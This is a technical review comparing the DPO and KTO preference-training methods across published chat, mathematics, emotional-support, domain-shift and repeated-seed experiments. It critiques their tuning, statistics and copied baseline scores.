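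They compared DPO, KTO, IPO and CPO by training on UltraFeedback from three starting points: Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat, the pretrained model without SFT, and Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. CPO drops the reference model from a DPO-like loss and adds an SFT loss on the preferred response. Every method used the same settings, with β = 0.1, a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a batch size of 8 and one pass through the data. These settings resemble the KTO paper's and may have hurt DPO's performance in the same way.

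When SFT was skipped, DPO and IPO scored below the SFT model on MT-Bench, while KTO and CPO roughly matched it. KTO's advantage over DPO without SFT therefore extends beyond Llama.

CPO coped too, which fits the idea that KTO can do without SFT because it, like SFT, directly promotes good responses.

But the result supports only part of the original claim. The test shows that KTO can roughly replace SFT for chat on Mistral 7B. It doesn't show that KTO alone matches SFT followed by KTO, which is a higher standard, so running SFT first may still help.

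### Twelve tests with fixed answers

Besides MT-Bench, Saeidi and colleagues ran twelve benchmarks with known answers. KTO's clearest lead was on the mathematics benchmark. The table covers the other eleven, which test reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and reading.

| Starting point | DPO average | KTO average | Tests DPO won | Tests KTO won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 64.9 | 65.5 | 4 | 7 |
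| Mistral 7B without SFT | 67.7 | 68.0 | 4 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B instruct | 68.8 | 69.0 | 3 | 8 |

Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods. KTO won more tests than DPO from every starting point (one test without SFT was a tie), but by an average of 0.6 points or less, and each method had a single training run.

The paper's own summary makes the gap between DPO and KTO look wider than it is. It gives DPO's average over the seven reasoning tests after SFT as 65.64, against 68.83 for KTO, but the seven DPO scores actually average 68.29. The 65.64 figure matches DPO's average on the two question-answering tests, so it was probably copied from the wrong table.

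Even the remaining half-point of KTO's lead depends on one small test, causal judgment, where KTO scored 57.89 and DPO scored 51.57. The scores imply that the test had 190 questions, so KTO got 12 more right, a lead of only about 1.2 standard errors. Without that test, DPO would have the higher reasoning average.

Both methods scored higher on these eleven tests without SFT than with it, even though DPO without SFT did badly in chat. Most of the tests only require the model to choose among given answers, and several supply worked examples first. A model that rambles when it writes a reply can still rank four answers correctly. Training with DPO alone therefore seems to damage the model's writing more than its knowledge. SFT on UltraChat may also have lowered the model's accuracy on these tests.

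### The instruction-tuned model

Saeidi and colleagues trained Mistral's instruction-tuned model with DPO and KTO, and both scored 7.51 on MT-Bench. DPO did slightly better in the second turn of a conversation and KTO in the first. They describe KTO as the best method here, but IPO scored 7.60, and the SFT comparison model scored 7.47 without any preference training. Meng and colleagues used the same starting model and judge and found KTO ahead by 0.1, so the difference between DPO and KTO on MT-Bench was small in both studies.

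The largest reported gain was on TruthfulQA, where the SFT comparison model scored 49.5, KTO 67.0 and DPO 68.2. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the gain to preference training on an instruction-tuned model. However, Meng and colleagues measured 66.8 for the same Mistral model before any further training. It therefore seems that most of the difference arose because SFT on UltraChat lowered that score, while DPO and KTO hardly changed it.

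The amount of training may also have affected the ranking. Saeidi and colleagues found that all four methods did best on MT-Bench when trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 of the roughly 63,000 pairs. With their batch size of 8, that is 125 to 1,250 updates for a method that processes whole pairs, while a full pass takes about 7,900. Meng and colleagues used batches of 128, so a full pass took only about 490 updates. Long runs of small batches may have continued after the models reached their best performance, and DPO and KTO might not deteriorate at the same rate.

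### SimPER and the problem of copied scores

After the SimPO paper, other researchers reused its four settings to test new methods. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used them to test a method whose loss has no hyperparameters. Its tables show DPO ahead of KTO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings, which looks like a successful replication.

All 24 of the paper's AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench scores for DPO and KTO match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal, so it is not an independent replication, although it reports thorough tuning of each baseline. Separate training runs would not produce such a match. Even a single trained model usually gets a slightly different AlpacaEval score when it generates its responses again, because the software samples tokens at random.

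Other details point to copying. For Llama 3 base, the main table and the appendix of Meng and colleagues list the same AlpacaEval scores under different methods, including CPO. The scores in Xiao and colleagues match the main table. Both papers also give the KTO loss with a plus sign where the term for rejected responses needs a minus. Taken literally, this would train the model to make rejected responses more likely. The plus sign is probably a misprint that the second paper copied from the first, not an error in the code.

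A copying error put SimPO's scores on four tests, including GSM8K, in Xiao and colleagues' DPO row for the Mistral instruct model. As a result, KTO appears to beat DPO on GSM8K by 3.6 points, although DPO was ahead by 1.5 points in the original results.

Xiao and colleagues add scores on six newer tests, including IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. KTO beat DPO on IFEval in three settings, by 1.5 points on Mistral base, 3.5 on Llama 3 base and 12.5 on Mistral instruct, and lost by 4.5 on Llama 3 instruct. The 12.5-point gap is the least reliable because it comes from the row with the misplaced scores. These figures may also come from the models that Meng and colleagues had released. If so, they would be new measurements of old training runs and would not measure how much each method's results vary when models are retrained.

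The SimPO results and the matching SimPER scores count as one experiment. Researchers can reasonably reuse published baselines to save computing time if they say so, but readers are misled if they count each appearance as further evidence. A matching score for the starting model suggests reuse, since a group that repeats the SFT stage will rarely get the same number.

### Newer training runs

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, trained their own baselines to compare with another new method, EXPO. They used Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic-HH and IMDb film reviews, and GPT-4 compared the responses with the preferred responses in the data. Their main comparison uses DPO and IPO as baselines, so it does not show how KTO would have done.

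Their analysis of DPO still affects how much we can conclude from these benchmark results. If each pair of responses has only one label, as in many public datasets, the DPO loss can always fall further as the gap between the two responses grows. Its minimum then does not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. In practice the model stays near the reference because training stops early and the learning rate is low. The same reasoning applies to KTO if $z_0$ stays fixed. Chat scores therefore compare two models at the points where their training stopped, which depend on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as on β.

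The Llama 3 experiment by Qu and colleagues (2026) is a better candidate for a replication. They used the same training recipe, and their scores differ from the earlier ones, as expected from new runs. DPO led KTO by 2.3 points on the length-controlled win rate, compared with 4.0 points for Meng and colleagues.

Qu and colleagues, however, found a tie with Qwen3 8B. Separate training runs thus support a modest advantage for DPO in chat on Llama 3 8B after SFT, but not yet a general rule for models of that size. No group has published a chat comparison in which it also searched the higher learning rates recommended for KTO.

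## Comparisons on mathematics, dialogue and shifted domains

In chat, DPO had a modest advantage over KTO. The KTO paper reported its largest gain in mathematics, 13.5 points on GSM8K, but that figure came from models trained on chat data. Two 2024 studies instead used both methods to train models on mathematical solutions. DPO did better in one and KTO in the other, so the subject alone does not determine which method does better.

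### Corrupted digits on GSM8K

Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, made preference pairs from the worked solutions to the GSM8K training problems. They split each solution into steps, left out steps without digits, and used each remaining step as the preferred response. To make the rejected response, they replaced every digit in that step with a random one. For example, the preferred step "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May" is paired with the rejected step "Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May".

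The starting model, Falcon2-11B, went through SFT on the correct steps, with three passes through the data, and then through preference training. Both stages used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The scores below are accuracies on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

| Base model | SFT | DPO | IPO | ORPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54.66 | 55.43 | 58.91 | 56.40 | 55.42 | 54.59 |

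KTO solved 57 fewer problems than DPO and one fewer than the base model. The 4.3-point gap between DPO and KTO is 2.2 times its standard error of 1.9 points, and random choice of problems alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. In a later experiment in the same paper, what appears to be the same DPO configuration scored 58.30, which would narrow the gap to 3.7 points, or 1.9 standard errors.

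Lahlou and colleagues write that they tuned each method separately and extensively, but they searched more widely for DPO. They varied the learning rate, optimiser, number of passes and β for DPO, but only β for KTO and IPO, which kept DPO's learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ and its single pass. They also chose settings by accuracy on the GSM8K test set, which inflates every method's score, and probably DPO's most because it had the widest search.

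KTO may have been undertrained. Under Ethayarajh and colleagues' recommendations, its learning rate here could be as high as 8 × 10⁻⁵. KTO's score differs from the SFT model's by 0.8 points, less than half a standard error, as we would expect if training had hardly changed the model. An unlucky choice of β is a less likely explanation, because KTO's β was chosen on the test set and KTO still did not beat SFT.

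ORPO's score is weak evidence of how well the method works, because its best settings were the lowest learning rate tried, 10⁻⁸, and the lowest weight on the preference term. Training with these settings barely changes a model, and the score is within 0.01 points of the SFT model's.

The source of the rejected steps made a larger difference than the choice of loss. Lahlou and colleagues took rejected steps from a weaker model and also corrupted their digits. DPO then scored 56.10 with steps from Llama 7B and 53.68 with steps from Gemma 2B. With three rejected steps for each correct one, DPO scored 59.29 when all three were plain digit corruptions and 51.40 when all three came from Gemma. Lahlou and colleagues tested KTO only on plain digit corruptions, the kind of error that worked best for DPO.

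*PORT* cites Saeidi and colleagues as confirming that DPO outperforms its variants, but that study concluded in favour of KTO. This leaves *PORT* as one moderately strong result for DPO, on one model and one kind of synthetic error.

### Checked solutions in Eurus

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, found the opposite order. They built Eurus, a family of models for mathematics, coding and logic, from Mistral 7B and CodeLlama 70B. Their dataset, UltraInteract, has about 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Language models wrote the solutions, and known answers determined which were correct. In many of the problems, the model gets feedback on failed attempts and tries again over several turns.

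After SFT, they trained the 7B model with DPO, KTO and NCA, another loss that scores each response separately. The table shows results for the five single-turn mathematics tests, the two other tests with the widest gaps, and the average over all twelve.

| Test | SFT | DPO | KTO | KTO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus | 52.1 | 51.0 | 55.0 | +4.0 |
| MATH | 32.6 | 28.3 | 33.2 | +4.9 |
| TheoremQA | 20.0 | 20.9 | 20.6 | −0.3 |
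| SVAMP | 82.2 | 78.7 | 84.4 | +5.7 |
| ASDiv | 84.1 | 83.8 | 85.0 | +1.2 |
| Multi-turn mathematics | 28.4 | 32.4 | 43.6 | +11.2 |
| LeetCode programming | 20.0 | 8.3 | 18.9 | +10.6 |
| Average of twelve tests | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.8 | +4.3 |

KTO beat DPO on ten of the twelve tests, and DPO scored below the SFT model on eight. The multi-turn mathematics scores are consistent with a test of 225 problems, and the LeetCode scores with a test of 180. If those sizes are right, KTO leads by about 2.5 standard errors on the mathematics test and about 3 on LeetCode. With KTO ahead on so many tests, the difference between these two trained models is real.

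On most of the mathematics tests, KTO's gain over SFT is much smaller than its lead over DPO. On MATH, KTO gained 0.6 points and DPO lost 4.3, so most of the gap between them comes from DPO's decline. The exception is multi-turn mathematics, where KTO gained 15.2 points. Yuan and colleagues point out that SFT had used only single-turn data from UltraInteract, so part of any multi-turn improvement comes from the new data. But DPO trained on the same new data and gained only 4.0 points.

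DPO training of the 70B model failed because the implied rewards fell without limit. KTO raised that model's average from 57.1 to 58.4. The failure is evidence that DPO can be fragile on such data, but a lower learning rate might have prevented it, so the run doesn't show how well-tuned DPO would have scored at 70B.

The training data were also less purely mathematical than the tests. The preference stage used UltraInteract and 340,000 AI-graded chat pairs from UltraFeedback, which made up about 61% of the total. Those chat pairs could have caused some of DPO's decline.

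Yuan and colleagues add that earlier research had seen DPO degrade reasoning while some newer algorithms helped. As examples of newer algorithms helping, they cite the KTO paper and Mitra and colleagues' *Orca-Math* (2024), but only in passing and without scores, so the citation does not establish how large any difference between DPO and KTO was.

### Why DPO might harm reasoning

Yuan and colleagues tracked the implied rewards during training to find out why DPO had done worse. Under DPO, KTO and NCA, the incorrect solutions became less likely and the gap between correct and incorrect solutions widened. The correct solutions became more likely under KTO and NCA, whereas under DPO they became less likely than at the start, though more slowly than the incorrect ones.

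The DPO loss allows the probability of a preferred response to fall, since it depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Yuan and colleagues argue that this does little harm in conversation, where a prompt has many acceptable answers, but much more in reasoning, where wrong solutions greatly outnumber right ones. If a correct solution loses probability, most of the text that could take its place is wrong.

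Their evidence for this is suggestive. At the end of training, the correct solutions had the highest implied reward under KTO, then NCA, then DPO, and the average scores followed the same order (48.8, 48.1 and 44.5). But three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. At 70B, NCA scored slightly higher than KTO.

They also built a separate reward model, which scores solutions instead of writing them, and this gave a cleaner test of the idea. For pairs from UltraInteract, its loss combines a comparison with two absolute terms, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the model's scores for the correct and the rejected solution:

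$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)}_{\text{comparison}}\; \underbrace{-\log \sigma(r_c) - \log \sigma(-r_r)}_{\text{absolute}}$$

The absolute terms treat a pair much as pair splitting does, with the reference point fixed at zero. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test for reward models, the full loss scored 87.0. Removing the absolute terms lowered the score to 77.5, and removing the comparison lowered it to 84.2. So absolute labels helped this model tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but the test doesn't measure whether they help a model write correct solutions.

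*PORT* provides a test of the account, because a GSM8K step also has few right versions and very many wrong ones. In its experiments, DPO improved on SFT by 3.5 points and KTO did not improve on it, so a narrow set of right answers is not enough to make DPO harmful. Qu and colleagues also found that training Llama 3 with DPO on UltraFeedback pairs raised its GSM8K score by nearly six points.

The mechanism could still be correct. Lahlou and colleagues report accuracy but not implied rewards, so the correct steps in their DPO run may not have become less likely. One reason to expect this is that a GSM8K step is a single sentence, while UltraInteract solutions average about 1,200 tokens across all their turns. If training makes every token 1% less likely, a 20-token step becomes 18% less likely, but a 1,200-token solution becomes about 170,000 times less likely. DPO can let the probability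 of correct solutions fall, and this may therefore matter mainly when solutions are long. Nobody has tested this by running DPO and KTO on the same problems with solutions of different lengths.

### Emotional support conversations

Dialogue with a person in distress has no single correct reply. In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose one of eight support strategies at each turn, such as validating an emotion or offering a different perspective, and then use it in their reply.

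A tree search expanded 100 existing dialogues into 423. At each turn, GPT-4o mini wrote replies that followed different strategies and scored how the conversation went from there. High-scoring replies became preferred responses, and low-scoring alternatives at the same turn became rejected ones. This produced 3,113 preferred and 8,157 rejected replies.

For KTO, Zhao and colleagues split the pairs into individual responses and removed duplicates. Each preferred response had on average 2.6 rejected alternatives, so splitting alone would have repeated many preferred responses. After deduplication, only about 28% of the labels were desirable. In five of the six KTO runs, Zhao and colleagues partly corrected for this imbalance by weighting undesirable responses at 0.3 to 0.6 and desirable ones at 1.

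The comparison covered three instruction-tuned models, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Macro-F1 measures how accurately a model picks strategies, counting every strategy equally, while weighted F1 gives common strategies more influence. Strategy bias measures how much a model over-uses certain strategies, so lower is better.

| Model and training | Macro-F1, DPO | Macro-F1, KTO | Weighted F1, DPO | Weighted F1, KTO | Bias, DPO | Bias, KTO |
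|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 33.11 | 32.60 | 39.21 | 36.63 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 34.51 | 32.80 | 41.11 | 38.15 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full | 28.78 | 25.56 | 34.39 | 38.44 | 1.92 | 1.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 23.16 | 22.91 | 32.26 | 30.82 | 2.09 | 2.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B, full | 35.61 | 39.73 | 47.95 | 48.87 | 1.54 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LoRA | 35.77 | 35.89 | 52.34 | 48.53 | 1.23 | 0.99 |

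DPO had the higher macro-F1 in four of the six settings, but the two methods nearly tied on average, at 31.8 for DPO and 31.6 for KTO. KTO had the lower bias in five of the six. It also did relatively better with full fine-tuning than with LoRA. With full fine-tuning, KTO had the higher weighted F1 for two of the three models and the higher ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between a model's reply and a reference reply, for all three. With LoRA, DPO scored higher on both measures for every model.

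Each figure comes from one run. Zhao and colleagues adjusted β for each method, and for KTO they also adjusted the two weights. Again, both methods used the same learning rate, between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, although KTO's developers recommend raising it.

KTO's lower bias may come more from the data than from the loss. DPO promotes a preferred reply once for every rejected reply paired with it, so turns with many rejected replies count for more. KTO without duplicates counts each preferred reply once, which could spread the training more evenly over strategies. Zhao and colleagues did not run KTO with the duplicates left in, so this is an interpretation.

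The labels are also noisier than in the mathematics datasets. In a check of 100 pairs, human evaluators favoured the preferred reply's strategy in 61% of judgments and the rejected reply's in 15%. For empathy, the figures were 46% and 33%. The KTO paper predicts an advantage for KTO when labels are noisy, but KTO showed none on strategy accuracy.

### Training on one domain, testing on another

People who use a model rarely keep to the kind of prompt it trained on. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on preferences from one domain, called the source, and tested them on another, the target. They used three tasks:

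- summarisation, from Reddit posts to news articles;
- helpful answers, from an engineering forum to a cooking forum;
- safety, from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm.

They also varied the data in the SFT stage. In one setup, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote new responses for the target domain. They used these responses first as the SFT data and then as the preferred responses, with the original human-written text as the rejected ones. The table shows the percentage of Llama's summaries that GPT-5 nano preferred to the human reference.

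| SFT data | Preference data | DPO, source | DPO, target | KTO, source | KTO, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | source | 85.17 | 38.29 | 79.00 | 41.00 |
| source | source | 89.87 | 58.09 | 81.06 | 51.10 |
| both domains | source | 87.72 | 68.50 | 60.92 | 55.40 |
| target | source | 67.83 | 56.82 | 65.05 | 56.41 |
| written by larger model | written by larger model | 95.79 | 78.50 | 95.37 | 83.01 |

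Karouzos and colleagues call the drop in score from source to target the generalisation gap. KTO has the smaller gap in all five rows, most clearly after SFT on both domains, where it drops 5.5 points against DPO's 19.2. But a method can have a small gap because it learned little from the source. In that row, KTO scored slightly below the SFT model it started from, which scored 61.56 on the source and 57.31 on the target, while DPO improved on both domains. DPO is still better for news summaries despite its larger gap, scoring 68.50 against KTO's 55.40.

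DPO had the higher target win rate in three rows, and KTO in two: the run without SFT and the run on the larger model's responses. On the cooking forum, the order changed with the SFT data. Llama's win rates there were 61.45 for DPO and 58.95 for KTO after SFT on engineering questions, 58.80 for DPO and 66.29 for KTO after SFT on both forums, and 64.69 for DPO and 58.29 for KTO after SFT on cooking questions. These reversals make it hard to attribute the differences to the loss.

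KTO's clearest successes were in safety. The table shows the share of OLMo's responses to violence-related prompts that OpenAI's moderation system did not flag as unsafe.

| SFT data | Preference data | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | source | 58.12 | 76.49 |
| both domains | source | 65.65 | 64.99 |
| target | source | 60.77 | 59.31 |
| written by larger model | written by larger model | 63.14 | 95.77 |

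The first row matches the pattern in chat, where KTO's advantage was largest in models that had skipped SFT. In the last row, the SFT model scored 95.64 before preference training, so KTO preserved its safe behaviour and DPO reduced it by about a third. This fits Yuan and colleagues' account fairly well if safe replies to a dangerous request are seen as a small set that DPO allows to become less likely. On Llama, however, the DPO model trained on such data stayed above 95%.

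The study also measured semantic diversity. Llama wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles at a temperature of 1, and the diversity score is one minus the average similarity between summaries of the same article.

| SFT data | SFT only | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| source | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| both domains | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| target | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| written by larger model | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

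After SFT on the source, KTO kept nearly all of the SFT model's diversity, while DPO lost almost half of it. When the larger model had written the data, both methods produced nearly uniform summaries because SFT had already removed the variety.

A difference in learning rates undermines all of these comparisons. DPO used 10⁻⁵ and KTO used 8 × 10⁻⁷, 12.5 times lower, although KTO seems to need a higher rate than DPO. A model trained at a lower rate will usually keep more of its diversity and earlier safety training and learn less from new preferences, and KTO did all three in several of these runs. The low rate cannot explain all of KTO's results, since KTO still raised Llama's source win rate from 59.57 to 81.06 after SFT on Reddit summaries. But it does make the safety and diversity results poor evidence about the losses themselves.

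### What could explain the different orders

None of these studies isolates the cause, so what follows is interpretation.

*PORT* and Eurus both used tasks with clear right answers, but DPO did better in *PORT* and KTO did better in Eurus, so having clear answers does not explain the pattern. Noise explains it only partly. The KTO paper predicts that DPO will do better on clean data, which fits *PORT*, whose labels have very little noise. Eurus's correctness labels were also clean, yet KTO did better there, although the UltraFeedback pairs in the training mixture may have added enough noise to help it.

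A better candidate is whether the preferred responses contain anything the model has not already learned. In *PORT*, SFT had already used the same correct steps three times, so the model had little left to learn from the desirable half of KTO's data, and KTO finished 0.8 points from its starting score. The runs on the larger model's responses were similar. KTO ended 0.4 points from the SFT model on Llama's news summaries and 0.1 on OLMo's safety score. DPO moved further from SFT in all three cases, rising 3.5 points in *PORT* and falling 4.9 on the summaries and 32.5 on the safety score.

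Eurus differed because its preference stage added multi-turn solutions that SFT had not covered, many of them from models much stronger than Mistral 7B. KTO's largest gain there was on multi-turn mathematics. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also found KTO ahead of DPO when a stronger model wrote the preferred response. But a low learning rate would also have kept KTO close to its starting point in both *PORT* and the domain-shift study, so either explanation fits those results.

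The synthetic errors in *PORT* may have given DPO an additional advantage. The two steps in a pair are identical up to the first changed digit. DPO subtracts one step's implied reward from the other's, so the shared tokens cancel exactly and the training signal falls on the first changed digit and what follows it. KTO scores each step separately. Its upward and downward pushes on the shared tokens roughly cancel at first, but once β times the rejected step's implied reward is 3 below β times the reference point, KTO pushes that step down with only 18% of its initial strength. The upward push from the correct step then dominates, and some of the training goes into tokens that were never wrong. Model-written errors, as in Eurus, usually share much less text with the correct solution, so DPO would gain less from the subtraction.

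One experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would train DPO and KTO on the same GSM8K solutions, with wrong steps that come either from random digits or from the model's own mistakes. SFT would use either those solutions or different ones. Each method would need its own search over learning rates, scored on problems outside the test set. If KTO matches DPO only when the preferred solutions are new to the model, the overlap with SFT is the cause of the gap. If a higher learning rate is enough for KTO to match DPO, *PORT*'s result was mostly due to tuning.

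## Repeated runs across model sizes

Nearly all the comparisons so far trained one model per method, so they could not measure how much scores vary between repeated runs. In March 2026, the developer of oxRL, an open-source training library with 51 algorithms, published a study of about 240 training runs, some of them repeated. It compared DPO, KTO and six other methods on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5B to 7B parameters.

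The models generated synthetic preference pairs from GSM8K problems for use as training data. Each run made three passes through the data in batches of eight prompts, and DPO and KTO both used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.1. Models up to 3B were fully fine-tuned, while the 7B model was trained with LoRA. In the table, SFT refers to supervised fine-tuning of the same starting model instead of preference training, and scores are percentages of GSM8K test problems solved.

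| Model | SFT | DPO | KTO | KTO minus DPO | Distinct runs (DPO, KTO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.97 | 33.97 | 33.81 | −0.16 | 1, 1 |
| 1.5B | 54.36 | 49.08 | 51.15 | +2.07 | 3, 3 |
| 3B | 18.35 | 14.44 | 15.31 | +0.87 | 2, 1 |
| 7B, LoRA | 76.42 | 83.85 | 80.21 | −3.64 | 1, 1 |

The gap at 0.5B is two questions out of 1,319. At 1.5B, plain SFT beat both methods.

### Different seeds, identical models

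The numbers in the last column are low because of a programming error. The study originally ran three seeds per method at 0.5B and 1.5B and two at 7B, but the repeats gave identical results. DPO at 1.5B, for example, scored exactly 51.18 with all three seeds.

In these experiments, a new seed should have changed the order of the training examples. PyTorch's DistributedSampler sets that order, but the library never passed it the seed, so the sampler used its default seed of zero every time. The starting weights and the arithmetic were also the same, so every repeat except one IPO run at 0.5B made the same updates and produced the same model, and the apparent lack of variation between runs came from counting one run several times.

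The researcher disclosed the fault, fixed it, and retrained SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO at 1.5B with three seeds each. They also did a smaller set of new runs at 3B, but none at 0.5B or 7B.

| 1.5B model | Before the fix | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 49.08 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 | 51.15 |

DPO's three new scores were all lower than its original score. KTO's lead grew from 0.5 points to 2.1, although neither the method nor the data had changed.

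KTO beat DPO with every seed, but its scores varied by up to 4.3 points between runs, about twice its average lead. With three runs per method, a 95% interval for the difference is about −3 to +7 points. The study's standard deviations, 1.77 for KTO and 0.61 for DPO, slightly understate the spread because the calculation divides by the number of runs. The usual formula divides by one fewer and gives 2.17 and 0.75.

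### Five runs per method at 1.5B

A larger experiment compared DPO with 19 other losses at 1.5B parameters, using five seeds for each. KTO ranked tenth of the 20, with an average of 50.48 (standard deviation 2.11), and DPO ranked twelfth, with an average of 49.76 (standard deviation 2.27). If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 62% of such experiments (p = 0.62).

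The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.11^2 + 2.27^2}{5}} \approx 1.39$$

With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.31 standard errors on either side, which gives 0.72 ± 3.20 points. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a DPO advantage of roughly 2.5 points to a KTO advantage of roughly 3.9.

"No significant difference" means only that this interval includes zero. To show that two methods are practically equal, a researcher would choose the largest difference that doesn't matter, say one point, and check that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero. The usual equivalence test uses a 90% interval, which is −1.9 to +3.3 here. This rules out a gap of more than about 3.3 points, but not a gap of 2 points.

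The study claims more sensitivity than this. It reports an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, which it equates with a Cohen's *d* of 0.8. Cohen's *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation, so that would require a standard deviation of 1.25. The standard deviation for DPO and KTO was about 2.2, which makes one point a *d* of 0.46.

With five runs per method, the chance of detecting even a *d* of 0.8 is about 20%. The chance of detecting a true one-point gap between DPO and KTO is about 10%. The gap would have to be about 4.4 points for the chance to reach 80%.

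The study also set a stricter significance threshold of 0.0026 because it tested 19 losses against DPO. At that threshold, the gap would have to be about 7.5 points to be significant. ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points, but its p-value of 0.013 did not meet the threshold. Even without the stricter threshold, detecting a one-point difference between DPO and KTO 80% of the time would take about 75 runs of each.

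The researcher concludes that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about one point, compared with about 50 for model size. The data support the claim that loss function matters much less than size here, but they can't establish that its effect is about one point.

This experiment also has an unresolved problem with its seeds. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, which suggests that the data-ordering fault was still present. Yet all 20 losses have some spread in their test scores, and identical models should have given identical answers because the evaluation always chose the most likely next token. The scores for DPO and KTO vary enough that their runs probably did differ, but the calculations above are reliable only if the reported spreads are accurate.

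### Variation in other experiments

*CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can infer a sequence of physical events from observations, provides a second measurement of how much KTO runs vary. Two KTO runs on Qwen3.5-9B, with the same starting model and data, scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall. They scored 35.0% and 41.5% on sequences of four events, a difference of 13 answers out of 200, but both scored 14.5% on sequences of six events. Two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall. Two runs are too few to establish that KTO varies more than SimPO, and the comparison across seeds includes no DPO runs. The results do suggest that differences of a few points between KTO runs are not limited to small Qwen models or to GSM8K.

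If each method has a standard deviation of 2.2 points between runs, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 3.1. Two equally good methods would then differ by more than 3 points about a third of the time. Among the earlier single-run results, DPO's 4.3-point lead in *PORT* therefore looks less secure, but the original 13.5-point gain for KTO would still be far too large for the seed to explain. This is a rough guide, since variation may be smaller or larger with other models.

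### Why the 3B model scored so low

The 3B model scored far below the 1.5B model because of how it formatted its answers. The main results use strict scoring, which accepts a final answer only in the expected format. The researcher also tried flexible scoring, which extracts a number from the response even when the format is wrong.

| Model | Training | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | DPO | 51.18 | 49.81 |
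| 1.5B | KTO | 51.71 | 51.18 |
| 3B | none | 10.69 | 62.93 |
| 3B | SFT | 18.04 | 44.28 |
| 3B | DPO | 16.45 | 42.91 |
| 7B, LoRA | DPO | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| 7B, LoRA | KTO | 80.21 | 82.49 |

These scores come from the runs before the seed fix. Under flexible scoring, the untrained 3B model solved 63% of the problems, so it could do the mathematics but usually gave the answer in the wrong format. Training with DPO raised its strict score by about 6 points and lowered its flexible score by 20. The gap between the two scores therefore narrowed mostly because the flexible score fell, although the researcher describes the narrowing as a partial repair of the format problem.

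KTO has no flexible score at 3B. Its 0.87-point lead over DPO under strict scoring is weak evidence because it is based on one KTO run and two DPO runs, and the KTO score falls between the two DPO scores of 16.45 and 12.43.

Answer format may also explain much of the improvement at 0.5B. verl's *Algorithm Baselines* (2025), a page of reference results for another training library, lists a GSM8K score of 49.6 for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct without further training. In the oxRL study, the same model started at about 19.6, and DPO and KTO raised it to about 34, still well below verl's figure. A different prompt and way of reading the answer can evidently change the score by 30 points, so some of the gains may come from learning to present answers as the test expects.

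### The 7B result and the claim about size

In the Qwen results, KTO was level with DPO at 0.5B, slightly ahead at 1.5B and 3.6 points behind at 7B. This differs from the pattern in *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization*, where KTO's advantage appeared in larger models, chiefly those that had skipped SFT.

The 7B gap is 48 questions (3.6 points), or 2.4 standard errors if we consider only the choice of questions. So DPO's lead on GSM8K is probably real for these two trained models. We don't know whether new training runs would repeat it, because the second seed at 7B produced the same models as the first. If runs at 7B vary as much as they did at 1.5B, two equally good methods would differ by 3.6 points or more about one time in four.

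Some of DPO's lead also comes from formatting, since the lead shrinks to 2.5 points (1.7 standard errors) under flexible scoring. Formatting had an even larger effect on SimPO, which ranked first of the five offline methods at 7B under strict scoring but fourth under flexible scoring. SimPO's rise from worst at small sizes to best at 7B, one of the study's main findings, therefore depends on the scoring method.

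The 7B runs also used LoRA, unlike the others. To check whether LoRA had caused the change in ranking, the researcher compared it with full fine-tuning at 3B, but only for SFT, DPO and SimPO. LoRA may affect KTO differently. In the emotional-support experiments by Zhao and colleagues, KTO did better relative to DPO with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, although those were single runs too.

Both methods improved the 7B model, which started at about 75.8. KTO added 4.4 points and DPO 8.0, while SFT added only 0.6. The result weakens the claim that KTO matches DPO from 1B upwards, but it is one comparison on one task. It also provides little evidence about models that have skipped SFT, since all the Qwen models had already been tuned to follow instructions.

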